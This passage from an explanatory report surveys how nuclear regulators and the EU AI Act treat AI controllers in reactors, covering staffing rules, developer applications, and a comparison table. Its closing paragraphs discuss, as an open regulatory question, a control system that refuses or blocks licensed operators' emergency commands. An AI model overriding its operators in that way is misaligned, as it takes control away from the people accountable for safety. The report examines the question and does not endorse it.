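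In 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend judging an AI system by the consequences of its failure and how much autonomy it has. A system that controls reactivity on its own therefore needs far more scrutiny than one that summarizes maintenance records. They also advise designing the rest of the plant to tolerate the AI's failure, because the probability of failure is hard to calculate. The separate protection system described in the previous sections follows this advice.

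The principles are not binding, and each country's ordinary law still governs staffing. A standard condition of British nuclear site licences requires suitably qualified people for work that may affect safety, and authorized people to supervise operations where appropriate. Canadian regulations require the "presence" of enough qualified workers to carry on the licensed activity safely. Neither sets a fixed crew size as the US rule does, so a developer could argue that no one needs to be on site, though the word "presence" makes this harder to argue in Canada.

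The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance that its member states may adopt. *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021) uses a graded scheme much like the American one, but with the numbering reversed, so level 1 is the strictest. In its example, protection systems belong in level 1 and accept no network data from less protected levels. A learned model at a less protected level could monitor the protection system through a one-way link but could not send it anything. The guidance concerns security and does not cover whether a plant needs operators.

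### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. This category does not list reactors, so how the Act applies to them depends on the definition of a safety component.

The definition covers a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system that shut down the reactor in an emergency would clearly qualify. For infrastructure, the Act's recitals narrow the definition to systems that protect it but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A learned controller that runs the plant every day might therefore not qualify, even though its failure could do more damage than a backup alarm's. The recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, which would probably exempt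 a detector of false sensor data, but the exemption would be doubtful if the detector could also shut down the reactor.

Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state. Stopping a reactor's controller does not by itself stop the reactor, so a simpler controller or an automatic shutdown would need to take over.

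These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Until then, only national nuclear law and existing European rules on nuclear safety and cybersecurity apply.

### What developers have asked for

In the best-known request, NuScale, which designs small water-cooled reactors, proposed that three licensed operators run up to 12 reactors from one control room. It submitted the plan in a topical report, which lets the regulator settle one technical subject before later applications rely on it. The NRC accepted the plan in 2021. It departs greatly from the usual staffing table, but the operators are still on site and at the controls.

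Oklo applied in 2020 to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor, arguing that the reactor needed no operator action to stay safe. The NRC rejected the application in January 2022 because the application lacked information about possible accidents and safety equipment. The NRC therefore never decided whether Oklo's proposed staffing was acceptable.

Westinghouse obtained approval in 2024 for a control platform that runs fixed logic on programmable chips. The company plans to use the platform in its eVinci microreactor and says it will support autonomous operation. Approval of the equipment does not permit anyone to use it to run a reactor unattended.

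Radiant has a pending NRC application for a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, connected with its 1-megawatt Kaleidos reactor. The Vanguard USA reports that the application covers receiving and storing fresh fuel and preparing it for the reactors. Fuelling and testing the reactors would need separate licences, so this application will not settle how many people must monitor a Kaleidos while it runs.

### Three practical questions

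| Regime | May a reactor run with nobody at the controls? | May a learning system perform a safety function? | May software refuse a licensed operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Parts 50 and 52, in force | Not without an exemption | No specific rule; the usual safety standards apply | No general rule; interlocks already do |
| US Part 53, in force | Possibly, if the NRC accepts the analysis | No specific rule | No specific rule |
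| US Part 57, proposed | Possibly, if an operator can still shut it down at once | No specific rule | Not an emergency shutdown; otherwise no specific rule |
| UK and Canada | No fixed crew; the regulator judges each case | No ban; the joint principles advise caution | No specific rule |
| IAEA guidance | Left to each country | Left to each country | Left to each country |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Left to national nuclear law | Yes, under the high-risk duties | The person in charge must be able to override it |

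The usual US safety standards, including IEEE 603, would be hard for a neural network to meet, because the developer must show in advance how safety equipment behaves. Developers could test a network in its final form if it stopped learning before approval, but continued learning would keep changing the approved design. Under 10 CFR 50.59, which the NRC would also apply to Part 57 plants, a licensee must assess many changes before making them and seek approval for the more significant ones. Even occasional retraining of a virtual sensor might need such an assessment.

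NRC guidance and rules offer some support both for and against letting a control system refuse operator commands. The highest of the five automation levels that Kim and colleagues reproduce describes a system that operators "cannot normally" disable, so the NRC's human-factors specialists have at least considered one. But section 50.54 lets a licensee depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it, no permitted action would be adequate, and a senior operator approves. Part 57 would give generally licensed operators the same authority, because the NRC accepts that it cannot predict every situation.

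A controller that enforces the licence limits could block the action that this provision allows. The provision permits the operator to depart from the limits, but it does not expressly require the designer to provide a way to bypass the software. For an unstaffed plant, the NRC would have to decide whether to require one when it reviewed the design.
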